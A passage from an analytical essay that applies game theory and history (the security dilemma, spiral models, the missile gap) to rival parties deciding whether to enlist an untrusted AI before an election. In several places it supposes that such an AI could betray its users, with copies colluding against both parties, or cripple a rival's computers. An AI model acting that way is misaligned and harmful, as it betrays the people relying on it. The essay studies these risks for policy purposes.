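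Models of racing to build an AI support the same conclusion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. When the perceived harm from losing control is low, evenly matched states race. When it is higher, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and when it is higher still, each pauses regardless. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, polls and government summits. But a poll on whether AI threatens humanity is weak evidence about what a party's leaders would do six weeks before an election.

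In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs exceed the first mover's advantage. But in their model both countries perceive the same benefits and risks, so neither has to wonder whether the other is unusually reckless. In the running example, that doubt is the main reason cooperation fails. If the parties knew each other's costs, they could safely agree to abstain whenever neither was a committed enlister, which is 81% of the time.

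### When one side's AI endangers both

Baliga and Sjöström assume that what a faction gives up by enlisting is the same whether or not its rival enlists, and they acknowledge that this makes their game less general. The assumption may be close enough to the truth for weapons, but it probably isn't for an untrusted AI, because an AI that the Blues let into government could turn on the Reds as well.

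Because both sides share the danger, each seems at first to have more reason to abstain. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue similarly that a race to superintelligence would heighten the risk of losing control of the AI, among other dangers, so states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A trust dilemma has the structure of Rousseau's stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

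That is a good reason to abstain together but a much weaker one to abstain alone. The Reds face the danger from the Blues' AI whether or not they enlist one themselves, so however large that danger is, only the extra danger they would add by enlisting matters to their decision.

The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' appendix imply that racing can add much less danger when a rival is already racing. In one example, two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, each runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins by racing, and there is little uncertainty about how capability turns into victory. A state that races adds about 12 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if its rival pauses, but less than 3 if its rival is already racing. So a state will match its rival's pause once it thinks losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but it will pause while its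 rival races only once it thinks losing control is nearly 9 times as bad.

In this model, a race to superintelligence has one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. When two parties each enlist an AI, both AIs gain access, so the second enlistment should add more danger than the second racer does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post with a similar model, makes the same one-winner assumption. Its author notes in a comment that if the loser's AI could also cause disaster, pausing could be the best choice whatever the rival did.

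The conflict game can account for this with one change. A faction's cost is still c if it enlists alone, but some multiple of c if its rival has enlisted too. This extension is new and does not come from Baliga and Sjöström. The other numbers stay at g = 1, d = 8 and C = 10.

- If the multiple is 1.5, so that a second enlistment is half as costly again, 24% of factions enlist.
- If it is 1, as in the original game, 33% enlist.
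- If it is 0.8, the climb stops at 50%.
- If it is 0.5, everyone enlists.

The last result has the same cause as the earlier one with d at 11. A party with the highest possible cost, 10, would lose only 5 by enlisting alongside its rival, less than the 8 it would lose by abstaining alone. Halving the extra cost has therefore turned every committed abstainer into a conditional faction.

Strong enough fear of the AI prevents this. With C at 20 and the extra cost still halved, a fifth of factions remain committed abstainers and only about 8% enlist. The result is also less certain when committed enlisters are very rare. If g is 0.1 and C is 10, enlistment stops climbing at about 5%, although the expectation of universal enlistment would again be self-fulfilling.

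The realistic multiple depends on facts about the AI that nobody knows yet. It would be below 1 if a single betrayal did most of the possible damage. It could be above 1 if two copies of the same model, one in each party, worked together against both parties.

### Two parties judging the same AI

The original game also treats the two sides' costs as independent, so the Reds learn nothing about the Blues' cost from their own. Baliga and Sjöström defend this for weapons by citing factors specific to a country or its leader, such as the prestige of leading a nuclear state or other uses for the money. Some of c is private in this way for the Reds and Blues too. But both parties are judging the same AI, probably from the same news reports, so if the Reds find it alarming, the Blues probably do too.

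In the extreme case, the two parties' costs are nearly identical, and each party's cost includes a slight difference that only it can see. According to Baliga and Sjöström, the parties then settle on whichever outcome is less risky given their doubts about each other. In the running example, the cutoff is then 4.5. A party exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival is equally likely to be just below it or just above, so it sees a 0.5 probability that the rival enlists, and 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5.

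The parties now nearly always make the same choice, so very few abstain while their rival enlists. Both enlist about 45% of the time, up from 11% with independent costs, and both abstain about 55% of the time, up from 44%. Whether this is better than the independent case depends on how bad it is for a country when both main parties rely on an AI that neither trusts. Real factions presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, where the theory is less clear-cut. A Red party that isn't very afraid of the AI will suspect that the Blues aren't either, which feeds the spiral, while a very frightened Red party has some reason to think the Blues are frightened too and so less likely to enlist.

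In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) conclude that when rivals are unsure of each other, more weapons no longer reliably deter an attack, and unequal military strength can make peace easier to keep. If this carries over to AI, giving both parties equally good help would not necessarily make either safer.

### Watching the rival, and having more than one

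The parties in the game choose once, without seeing each other's choices, but real parties can observe their rival and change their minds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies such a contest between two firms that can speed up or pause their AI development at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of that research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

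When the risk is low, the only stable pattern is both firms racing. At intermediate risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high, only holding back is stable. This fits the effect of C in the conflict game. Restraint is possible partly because each firm can see a rival pull ahead and respond. Fudenberg and Koh also look at firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until they are deployed. A longer delay before deployment lets a firm build a bigger lead in secret, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

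The Reds might not find out until after the election that the Blues had enlisted the AI, so treating their decision as a single blind choice is probably close to accurate. If they could reliably detect enlistment within a week, they could abstain, see what the Blues did, and lose only a week. The two firms in the model also know each other's payoffs, so it doesn't cover the case where each fears that the other is a committed enlister.

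A third party would usually make enlistment more likely. Suppose the Greens join the contest, and any party loses 8 if it abstains while at least one rival enlists, and gains 1 from enlisting only if neither rival does. The same calculation then puts enlistment at 76%, up from 33% with two parties, and all three abstain only about 1% of the time. If each rival's enlistment did half the harm instead, enlistment would stay at 33%. Roussel and colleagues also expect a mutual pause to be harder with more players, though they did not model it.

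### When a rival's enlistment is a reason to abstain

In the case described so far, the more likely the Blues are to enlist the AI, the more the Reds want to. Economists call such choices strategic complements. The opposite case, strategic substitutes, resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants to swerve only if the other won't. In the lecture slides *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, Baliga (2023) sums up the difference by saying that fear sometimes causes escalation and sometimes deterrence.

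Enlisting would be a substitute if having the AI in both parties were so dangerous that each would rather lose the election. Suppose that when both enlist, each loses a further 9 on top of its own cost. The Reds would then lose at least 9 by enlisting alongside the Blues, but only 8 by abstaining while the Blues enlist, so no party would want to match an enlisting rival. The 10% with costs below 1 would still enlist against a rival that was sure to abstain, but fear that the rival will also enlist deters some of them, and enlistment drops to 8.3%.

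The effect of a reputation for hostility also depends on whether choices are complements or substitutes. When they are complements, the side with the milder reputation feels more threatened, and may act aggressively where its rival, if equally hostile, would hold back. When they are substitutes, the milder side backs down and the fiercer one grows bolder, as Baliga and Sjöström showed in 2009. A party that expects its rival to back down therefore has a reason to look reckless.

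It would be dangerous for the Reds to misjudge whether joint enlistment carries the extra loss of 9. Suppose they leak convincing proof that they have enlisted the AI, hoping to frighten the Blues into abstaining. If the extra loss applies, no Blue party of any type enlists. In the original game, which doesn't have that loss, the same leak makes every Blue party enlist except the committed abstainers, so the chance that the Blues have the AI rises from 33% to 80%.

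## How uncertain evidence turns suspicion into action

Two weeks after the first rumour, a Red volunteer says she saw the AI open on a Blue organiser's screen, though he may only have been using it to correct his spelling. The conflict game leaves out such news, because each party chooses without hearing anything about its rival. Real parties constantly hear about their rivals, but most of it is poor evidence. The Reds still have to decide how much the report should change their minds, and a fairly small change can be enough to make them act.

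### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky divide the uncertainty between rivals into three parts. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is imperfect observation of what the adversary does. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived or how much trust it has left.

One glance at a rival's screen can involve mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding. The Reds mistrust the Blues because they don't know how reluctant the Blues are to enlist the AI. They misperceive the Blues if they take a spelling check for a campaign plan. There is also a misunderstanding if the Blues never learn that anyone saw the screen, because when the Reds enlist the AI the following week, the Blues will think the Reds started it.

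Jervis's 1976 book has "misperception" in its title, but by these definitions it is mostly about mistrust, along with errors of judgement. People who model conflict have studied misunderstanding the least, although it is easy to find in practice. At a security conference in 2022, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that his country's policy on Taiwan had not changed and that China's apparently had. The Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, said at the same conference that the mainland was not the one changing the status quo. If both men were sincere, each thought his own side was not changing anything, and neither fully understood that the other thought it was.

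### What one alarm can do

Take a Red party whose cost of enlisting, c, is 4. In the running example, where the gain from enlisting alone is 1 and the loss from abstaining alone is 8, this party abstains as long as it puts the chance of Blue enlistment below

(c − g) / (d − g) = 3 / 7 ≈ 43%.

At first, the Reds put the chance that the Blues have enlisted the AI at 33%, the share of factions that enlist in that example, so they abstain. Then they get an alarm, such as the volunteer's report. Suppose this kind of alarm always sounds when a rival has enlisted the AI, and also sounds for one in five rivals that abstained, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Out of 300 Blue parties, 100 would enlist and set off the alarm, and 40 of the 200 that abstained would set it off too. Since 100 of the 140 alarms are true, the Reds should raise their estimate to 71% after hearing one, so they enlist.

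Bayes' rule gives the chance after the alarm as p / (p + (1 − p)f), where p is the chance before the alarm and f is the false-alarm rate. The table applies this formula to other false-alarm rates and gives the share of all factions that would enlist the AI at each resulting level of suspicion.

| False-alarm rate | Chance of Blue enlistment after one alarm | Factions that would then enlist |
|---|---|---|
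| 5% | 91% | 74% |
| 20% | 71% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 67% | 43% | 40% |
| 100% | 33% | 33% |

A party with a cost of 4 could safely ignore an alarm only if it sounded for at least two-thirds of innocent rivals. The party was only ten percentage points from its limit before the alarm, so even unreliable evidence can push it over. A party that initially assumed only committed enlisters enlist would put the chance that its rival is enlisting at 10%. The same alarm would raise that to 36%, and the party would still abstain. Two campaign managers can therefore read the volunteer's report, reason correctly, and disagree about what to do because they began with different suspicions.

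An alarm can also miss a rival that has enlisted the AI. If this one detected only half of such rivals, the Reds' estimate would rise to 56%, which is still high enough for them to enlist it themselves. If it detected only a quarter, the estimate would rise to 38%, and they would abstain.

A second report raises the figure to 93% if it is independent of the first. If the second witness only heard the story from the volunteer, the figure should stay at 71%. The difference matters for a more cautious Red party, say one with a cost of 7, which would hold out at 71% but enlist the AI at 93%. In a campaign office where everybody talks to everybody, such a party could easily mistake a retelling of the first report for independent confirmation.

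This calculation shows how a belief changes, but it is not an equilibrium, because its starting figure of 33% comes from a game in which nobody hears alarms. If each party knew that the other was listening for alarms, the Blues would have to allow for Reds frightened by a false alarm, the Reds would have to allow for that adjustment, and the starting figure would change.

An innocent Blue party would struggle to bring the Reds' estimate back down. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that monitors' limited access to AI facilities leaves some doubt, and that how much doubt to accept is a political judgement.

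### When the same rivals meet again and again

A party that comes under false suspicion this month might clear its name next month. To see when it can, Acemoglu and Wolitzky model two rivals who meet repeatedly and take turns acting first. A peaceful first act sometimes looks aggressive to the side that acts second, but an aggressive one never looks peaceful. Each side is either "normal", which means it wants peace if it can expect the same from the other, or "bad", which means it is always aggressive. These types correspond to conditional factions and committed enlisters, and the model has no committed abstainers. Each side cares only about its payoff in the current round, so neither would abstain now to build trust for later.

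Suppose, for illustration, that both parties are conditional, but each starts with a 10% suspicion that the other is a committed enlister. Suppose also that the false-alarm rate is 5%, and that joint abstention is better than joint enlistment by the same amount that abstaining alone is worse. Then a party that acts first abstains if its suspicion is below about 47%.

In the first week the Reds do not enlist the AI, but the Blues wrongly conclude that they did. The Blues' suspicion jumps from 10% to 69%, and in the second week they enlist the AI themselves. What happens next depends on whether the Reds know about the Blues' mistake.

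If the Reds do, they see the Blues' enlistment as what any frightened party would have done. They match it for that week, but their suspicion stays at 10%. In the third week they abstain again, and the Blues have a 95% chance of seeing this correctly. If they do, they know for certain that the Reds aren't committed enlisters, since a committed enlister never abstains. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal sides always eventually reach lasting peace if both can see how each act was perceived.

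If the Reds don't know about the mistake, they have to guess why the Blues enlisted. The Blues might have misread the Reds last week, or the Reds might be misreading the Blues now, but both innocent explanations are unlikely, so the Reds' suspicion rises to 53% and they enlist in the third week. The Blues by now expect any Red party to enlist, whatever its type, so their suspicion stays at 69%. The error lasted only a few minutes, but neither party ever abstains again. Because both types of party would now behave the same way, neither party can learn anything more from watching the other.

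Secrecy about evidence could turn a recoverable mistake into this kind of trap. Suppose the Blues have a source inside Red headquarters and, to protect that person, say nothing about what they think they saw. The Reds then have no way to know that a misreading explains the Blues' conduct. An open accusation would be unpleasant and, in this case, unfair, but the Reds would at least know which charge to answer. Open accusation has a weakness that is absent from the model, where nobody can fake a perception. A committed enlister could invent a sighting to excuse what it meant to do anyway.

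Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider sides that remember only the rival's latest act, as when new leaders inherit a quarrel without knowing how it began. An aggressive act is alarming if the parties have just met, but if they have had many chances to fall out by accident, a current conflict is much weaker evidence about either side's character. In the running illustration, a Blue leader who sees the Reds enlist, but knows that there have been three chances for a misreading to start the conflict, would put the chance of facing a committed enlister at only 44%, low enough to try abstaining. If the Reds are normal, they abstain too, and the peace lasts until the next misreading.

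Acemoglu and Wolitzky use Colombia as their historical example. Liberals and Conservatives fought civil wars there on and off from 1851 to 1902. After four calmer decades, fighting resumed in the 1940s. When the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was murdered in 1948, mobs took to the streets of Bogotá, and the Conservatives interpreted the unrest as a Liberal move against them. Hard-line leaders negotiated the power-sharing agreement that ended the ensuing war in 1957. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that neither side had softened its aims.

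When memories are short, better information helps much less than we might expect. The next table keeps the same illustrative numbers and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Rounds between fresh starts | Rounds in which somebody enlists |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 9.7% |
| 1% | 12 | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 118 | 5.7% |

Making false alarms fifty times rarer reduces enlistment by less than half. When false alarms are rare, each alarm is stronger evidence against the rival, so the parties wait much longer before risking abstention again. However rare false alarms become, at least one party still enlists in nearly 6% of rounds, even though neither is a committed enlister. Reducing the initial suspicion from 10% to 5% would lower that figure to about 2.7%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that mediators and international organisations should address mistrust and misperception together.

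With an untrusted AI, even expecting cycles may be too optimistic, because cycles depend on a side being able to stop being aggressive whenever it likes. The Reds might find it hard to remove an AI that has spent a year inside their computers. If they couldn't remove it, one false alarm would be enough to trap the two sides, even if both knew exactly what had gone wrong.

### Fear without bias

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997) shows that a spiral can occur without the psychological failings that writers often blame for it, such as leaders jumping to conclusions or being unable to imagine that anyone fears them. In the paper's model, two states, each either greedy or a security seeker, choose whether to build up their weapons. Before choosing, each privately collects some unreliable intelligence about the other, so some security seekers begin fairly trusting and others begin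 afraid. Neither state knows how frightened its rival is.

In one pattern of play that Kydd analyses, greedy states and frightened security seekers build, while trusting security seekers show what they are by not building. A state that sees its rival building can't tell whether the rival is greedy or frightened, but it can rule out a trusting security seeker. Even an unbiased state therefore has good reason to become more suspicious. Similarly, in the running example, proof that the Blues have enlisted the AI raises the chance that they are committed enlisters from 10% to 30%.

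Kydd nevertheless doubts that such spirals cause much of the world's conflict. In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, he called a spiral tragic if both states only wanted security, and he expected tragic spirals to be "a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. Evidence is usually right, so two well-meaning states will mostly come to recognise each other's intentions, and most of the remaining conflicts will involve at least one state that really is greedy. He read the Cold War this way, with a security-minded and at first fairly trusting United States facing a suspicious and possibly expansionist Soviet Union.

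Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept this for rivals who meet once, but dispute it for rivals who meet repeatedly and forget how their conflict started. Better information makes tragic spirals of conflict less frequent but longer.

With six weeks until the election, the Reds and the Blues have time for only a few rounds, which seems to favour Kydd. But in the running example, which has a large uneasy middle group, neither party is a committed enlister in about half of the cases where both enlist, even though the game has only one round and no false alarms.

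### Imagining the rival's fears

Researchers have had discouraging results when they asked people to put themselves in their rivals' place, which would be an obvious remedy if the trouble is that the Reds misread the Blues.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, ran parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. They found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, and more of it among the Chinese. They report that taking the other country's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often led to escalation instead of cooperation. The effect depended on what people already believed about the other country, which makes sense because someone who is sure that a rival faction is plotting will imagine a plot when they take its perspective.

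People may also be bad at judging why others feel threatened. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, asked 839 Americans about either climate change or illegal immigration. Half rated their own reasons for finding the issue dangerous, on nine kinds of possible harm. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. The guessers did better than chance only if they also thought the issue dangerous. When those who didn't guessed wrong, they still landed closer to the truth than random wrong answers would, which suggests that they were trying. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not help. Sharing a party or an ideology with them mattered less than sharing their sense of danger.

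This setting was friendly and nobody was lying, so rivals would presumably do worse. Similarly, a Red leader who thinks the AI is harmless would have trouble guessing why Blue leaders are so frightened by the thought of Reds using it, even after trying hard to understand.

Abbe (2026) finds that the United States and China each assume their own good intentions are obvious, which is the blindness Butterfield described. Abbe also warns against assuming that everyone on the other side has the same motive. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the occupation authorities purged senior members of the Baath Party, partly because they believed these members must all be true believers in Saddam Hussein. The purge made the country much harder to stabilise. The Reds could make the same error about the Blues by treating one reckless organiser as proof of what the whole party wants.

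Some of the suspicion may be sensible. Abbe points out that mistaking a hostile group for a friendly one can do far more harm than the opposite mistake, which may be why people in so many cultures are wary of outsiders. The conflict game has the same asymmetry, since a Red party loses 8 by wrongly trusting the Blues and gains only 1 by catching them off guard. But this reasoning only works if false alarms do little harm, which isn't the case when a faction responds to one by enlisting an AI that may turn on its user.

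Group discussion doesn't reliably correct these errors either. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment in which groups made higher first estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, then changed them less when new information arrived. Resolve isn't the same as hostility, so the result applies only loosely to judgments of hostility. If it does apply, a Red campaign committee might be slow to react to the volunteer's report, and equally slow to relax once somebody had explained it.

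### Power and the sense of threat

A party that feels strong might be expected to worry less. The evidence points the other way.

Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, in *Shooting from the Hip*, argue that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and the assumptions of the deterrence model, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. Other experiments suggest that feeling powerful encourages intuitive judgement. In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour was six months away from its first nuclear bomb. All were told there was a 10% chance that the neighbour would eventually use nuclear weapons against them. Some read that their country was much stronger and had a 90% chance of destroying the nuclear programme in an attack. The rest read that the two countries were about equal and that an attack had a 10% chance of success. People in the stronger country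 rated the neighbour about a quarter of a point more threatening on a ten-point scale, even though the stated danger was the same. People who already believed that other countries had aggressive intentions towards China reacted most strongly.

A larger version with 1,434 American adults in May 2024 added a third group, whose country was much weaker than its neighbour. Compared with this group, people in the strong country were more likely to think the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They were also more confident in their assessment and saw the situation as more urgent. Their support for a preventive attack was higher by a much larger margin, 1.21 points out of ten, but this is weaker evidence because an attack by the strong country was also more likely to work. In a separate 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia's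 power was growing tended to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as more threatening.

The effects on perceived threat are small, and the Russian survey shows only a correlation. Still, they raise the possibility that if enlisting an AI made the Reds feel stronger, it would also make the Blues look more dangerous to them, even if the Blues had done nothing new. No experiment has tested this.

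### Partisans who expect the worst

The closest experimental parallel to the Reds and the Blues comes from research on American voters. Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,200 Americans in two studies for *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy*. Both Democrats and Republicans valued democratic characteristics such as free and fair elections, but each group badly underestimated how much the other did. In the first study, Democrats thought the average Democrat valued these characteristics 56% more than the average Republican did, while Republicans thought their own side valued them 82% more. In the second study, the figures were 77% and 88%.

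Such beliefs seem to affect what people will tolerate from their own side. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023) tested whether people let their own politicians undermine democracy because they expect their opponents to do it first. In a survey of 1,973 partisans, the more willing people thought the other party's supporters were to subvert democratic norms, the more willing they were to do so themselves. The survey alone couldn't establish which belief caused the other, so the researchers ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, that tried to directly change what people expected of their opponents.

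Braley and colleagues asked people seven questions about the other side's commitment to democracy and, after each answer, told them what the other side had actually said in surveys. People who received these corrections became less willing to undermine democracy or vote for candidates who would. The researchers report that their treatment later ranked first at reducing anti-democratic attitudes in a much larger contest at Stanford University, which tested 25 treatments chosen from 252 submissions on 32,059 participants. One participant complained to the ethics board that the researchers were spreading Republican propaganda, because they had shown that ordinary Republicans were more committed to democratic norms than Democrats tend to think.

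Many of the partisans Braley and colleagues studied behaved like conditional factions and became more restrained once they expected restraint from their opponents. This fits a stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma to which the researchers compare the situation.

It is less clear how far this would restrain a party's leaders. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of anti-democratic attitudes, finds that Americans of both parties overwhelmingly reject violations of democratic norms, but it also warns that leaders can undermine democracy without the public's support. A few people at Red headquarters could enlist an AI without consulting voters.

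There is also some evidence that politicians can't always justify undemocratic acts by invoking fear of their opponents. *Subverting Democracy in the Name of Democracy* describes two experiments in which 5,008 American and Polish participants read about a proposal to take control of election results or capture the media. The researchers varied which party made the proposal and how the party justified it. As expected, people tolerated more from their own party. But presenting the plan as a way to save democracy raised support only slightly, and only among the party's own supporters in Poland. This doesn't contradict Braley and colleagues, because hearing a politician make an excuse is different from believing that the other side is about to cheat, and the belief seems to be what matters.

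The correction worked because the researchers could give people true figures from surveys of what ordinary Democrats and Republicans thought. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many parties secretly rely on an AI, so a person trying to calm the Reds could offer them little more than assurances.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* describes how very able people in the United States, in the 1940s and again in the 1950s, believed they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian enemy and were wrong about what the enemy was doing.

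In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested in one. German chemists had split the uranium atom only months earlier. Many scientists later joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, because they feared that Hitler would have it first. But Germany decided in 1942 against a project on that scale, as Belfield notes, so the Americans had no competitor for most of the war.

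By late 1944, some people at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory, could see that the Germans had given up on building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat concluded that he no longer had a reason to be there and asked to leave. Very few of his colleagues did the same. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

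The original fear was reasonable. Given what Szilárd and Einstein knew in 1939 and the harm a German bomb could have done, even a fairly small chance of one justified their warning. Continuing the project after the fear had faded is much harder to defend. By 1944 it had a large staff, momentum and a second enemy to use the bomb against, so it continued despite news that would have kept it from starting.

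The second scare began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to another continent, and American experts feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would have many more long-range missiles than the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, later recalled that key experts were convinced they "were again in a desperate race" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). John F. Kennedy raised the issue in his 1958 Senate campaign and then in his run for president. According to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, he said that the country was losing the "satellite missile race" because of complacency, penny-pinching and other failings.

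According to Belfield, the Soviets had in fact decided in 1958 against a large build-up of such missiles. The missile gap was in the Americans' favor, according to American Heritage, and satellite photographs eventually showed this. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States.

Sputnik proved that the Soviets could build a powerful rocket, but it was much weaker evidence of how many missiles they planned to build. They would have launched it whether they planned to build ten or a thousand, so as a warning of a large buildup it had a very high false-alarm rate. Proof that the Blues have an account with the AI's developer would have the same weakness, since parties that use the AI only to check spelling have accounts too.

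Again, learning the truth did not undo the response. The missile gap disappeared from American politics soon after Kennedy took office, but his government kept building missiles, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen in silos. The experience did not make later estimates more careful either. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, for the remaining three decades of the Cold War the United States often tried to close gaps that it thought the Soviets were opening, and discovered much later that the Soviets had been struggling to catch up.

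Two selected cases can't show how often such fears are mistaken. Rivals do sometimes race, and a government that dismissed every alarm would eventually regret it. But the Americans had an easier problem than the Reds, because within a few years somebody could photograph the launch pads or walk through the factories, while the Reds might never find out that their alarm had been false.

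## Why moving first can look safer than waiting

The Reds have poor evidence and could wait for something better. But if the Blues enlist the AI while the Reds are still checking the volunteer's story, the Reds may lose the election before they learn whether it is true. The Blues may also be meeting to decide whether to enlist the AI, and they would have the same reason to hurry.

### The homeowner and the burglar

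The economist Thomas Schelling studied this pressure in the context of nuclear war. In one of his examples, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky recall, an armed homeowner runs into an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the homeowner might shoot for fear that the burglar will. The burglar can guess this and might shoot for that reason, which gives the homeowner more reason to shoot. One of them can end up dead even though neither wanted a fight.

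Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, called this compounding of fears a "multiplier" effect and asked whether it could trap two rational players who understood their predicament. It can in the conflict game, where having one faction in ten committed to enlisting the AI is enough to make a third of all factions enlist it.

In the burglar story, whoever shoots first stops the other from shooting back, but in the conflict game, the Blues could still enlist the AI the day after the Reds did. A faction gains by being the only one with the AI's help, so moving first helps only if it keeps the rival from getting that help in time. That could happen if the AI crippled the Blue campaign's computers in its first week, or if the election came before the Blues could catch up. The value of hurrying therefore depends on what the AI can do to a rival and how soon the rival finds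 out.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

In his 1978 article, Jervis names two conditions that determine how severe a security dilemma is. One is whether attack has the advantage over defence. In an arms race, a side can keep up cheaply if a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack. In a crisis, a side that would do better by attacking than by being attacked has a reason to strike first.

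Before 1914, European leaders remembered Bismarck's short, cheap and decisive wars and expected the next one to be similar. They armed heavily, and once war seemed likely they felt strong pressure to move first because they believed the attacker would have the advantage. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

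The other condition is whether rivals can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A fort cannot move, so it protects its owner without threatening a distant neighbour, and peaceful states that rely on forts can recognise each other. Most equipment is harder to classify. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops. But he thinks weapons that depend on surprise are almost always meant for attack. By that standard, a party that conceals its use of an AI looks more aggressive than one that admits it, even if both use it only to guard their computers.

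Combining the two conditions gives four cases. The table applies them to an AI that helps with computer security, a new use of Jervis's scheme.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can't tell attack from defence** | The AI finds weak points faster than anyone can fix them, and nobody outside can tell why a party is looking for them. Jervis calls this case "doubly dangerous". | The AI helps more with fixing weak points than with exploiting them. The Blues still can't tell what the Reds are doing, but they have less to fear from it. |
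| **Rivals can tell them apart** | Break-ins are easy, but preparing one leaves visible signs. A peaceful party can show that it isn't preparing an attack, and it gets some warning if its rival is. | Each party fixes its own weak points and can see that the other is doing no more than that. Jervis calls this case "doubly stable". |

It is hard to say whether today's AI systems favor attack or defense. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI could improve computer security but is also a potent tool for breaking it. The balance could shift with each new model and with how quickly a campaign's overworked staff install updates.

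An AI that guards computers has to know how intruders break in. If the Reds and the Blues use the same email software, every flaw the AI finds in the Reds' copy is also a way into the Blues' email.

Katzke and Futerman make a similar distinction. They think rivals could tell a project to build superintelligence apart from most civilian work, because the project would need enormous data centres. General-purpose AI is much harder to police, because its military and civilian uses look nearly the same and people use it everywhere. A faction that enlists an existing AI needs no new data centre, so the Reds and the Blues have the harder task of policing general-purpose AI.

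Even the "doubly stable" case is less safe with an untrusted AI than with a fort, because a party that asks the AI to guard its network has to give the AI access to it, and so still risks betrayal.

### When being first stops paying

A side has less reason to strike first if it can survive being struck. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling recommended forces that could survive an attack, arguing that they would reduce the dangers of pre-emption and false alarms. American bombers and missiles in the 1950s were often easy to destroy on the ground. Jervis suspected that the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had fully understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to use their weapons before losing them.

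For the Reds, surviving might mean keeping paper copies of the voter lists, having a second way to reach volunteers, and planning a campaign that could continue without its computers. These preparations reduce d, the loss from being the only side without the AI. If both parties prepare well enough to cut d from 8 to 4 in the running example, the share of factions that enlist falls from 33% to 14%, without either party having to trust its rival more.

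Moving first can also stop being worthwhile if the rival sees the move and responds. When neither side can see the other's choice, a Red party whose cost of enlisting, c, is 3 abstains only while it thinks the chance that Blue will enlist the AI is below (c − g) / (d − g) = 2/7, or about 28.6%.

Now suppose the Reds choose first, in full view of the Blues, and the Blues enlist the AI if the Reds do. The Reds can no longer win g, because they will never be the only side with the AI. If they enlist, they lose c. If they abstain, they lose d only if the Blues enlist anyway. So they abstain if they think the chance of that is below c/d = 3/8, or 37.5%.

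That margin can change the decision. In the next table, the Red party believes there is a one-in-three chance that its rival enlists the AI.

| What the Blues can see | Reds' average loss if they abstain | Reds' average loss if they enlist | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.67 | 2.33 | Enlist |
| The Reds' choice, accurately | 2.67 | 3 | Abstain |
| The Reds' choice, with a 10% false-alarm rate | 3.2 | 3 | Enlist |

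In the last row, some Blue parties that would otherwise abstain enlist because they wrongly think they saw the Reds enlist. This raises the Reds' chance of facing an enlisting rival from 33% to 40%. The highest suspicion at which the Reds would still abstain falls to 30.6%.

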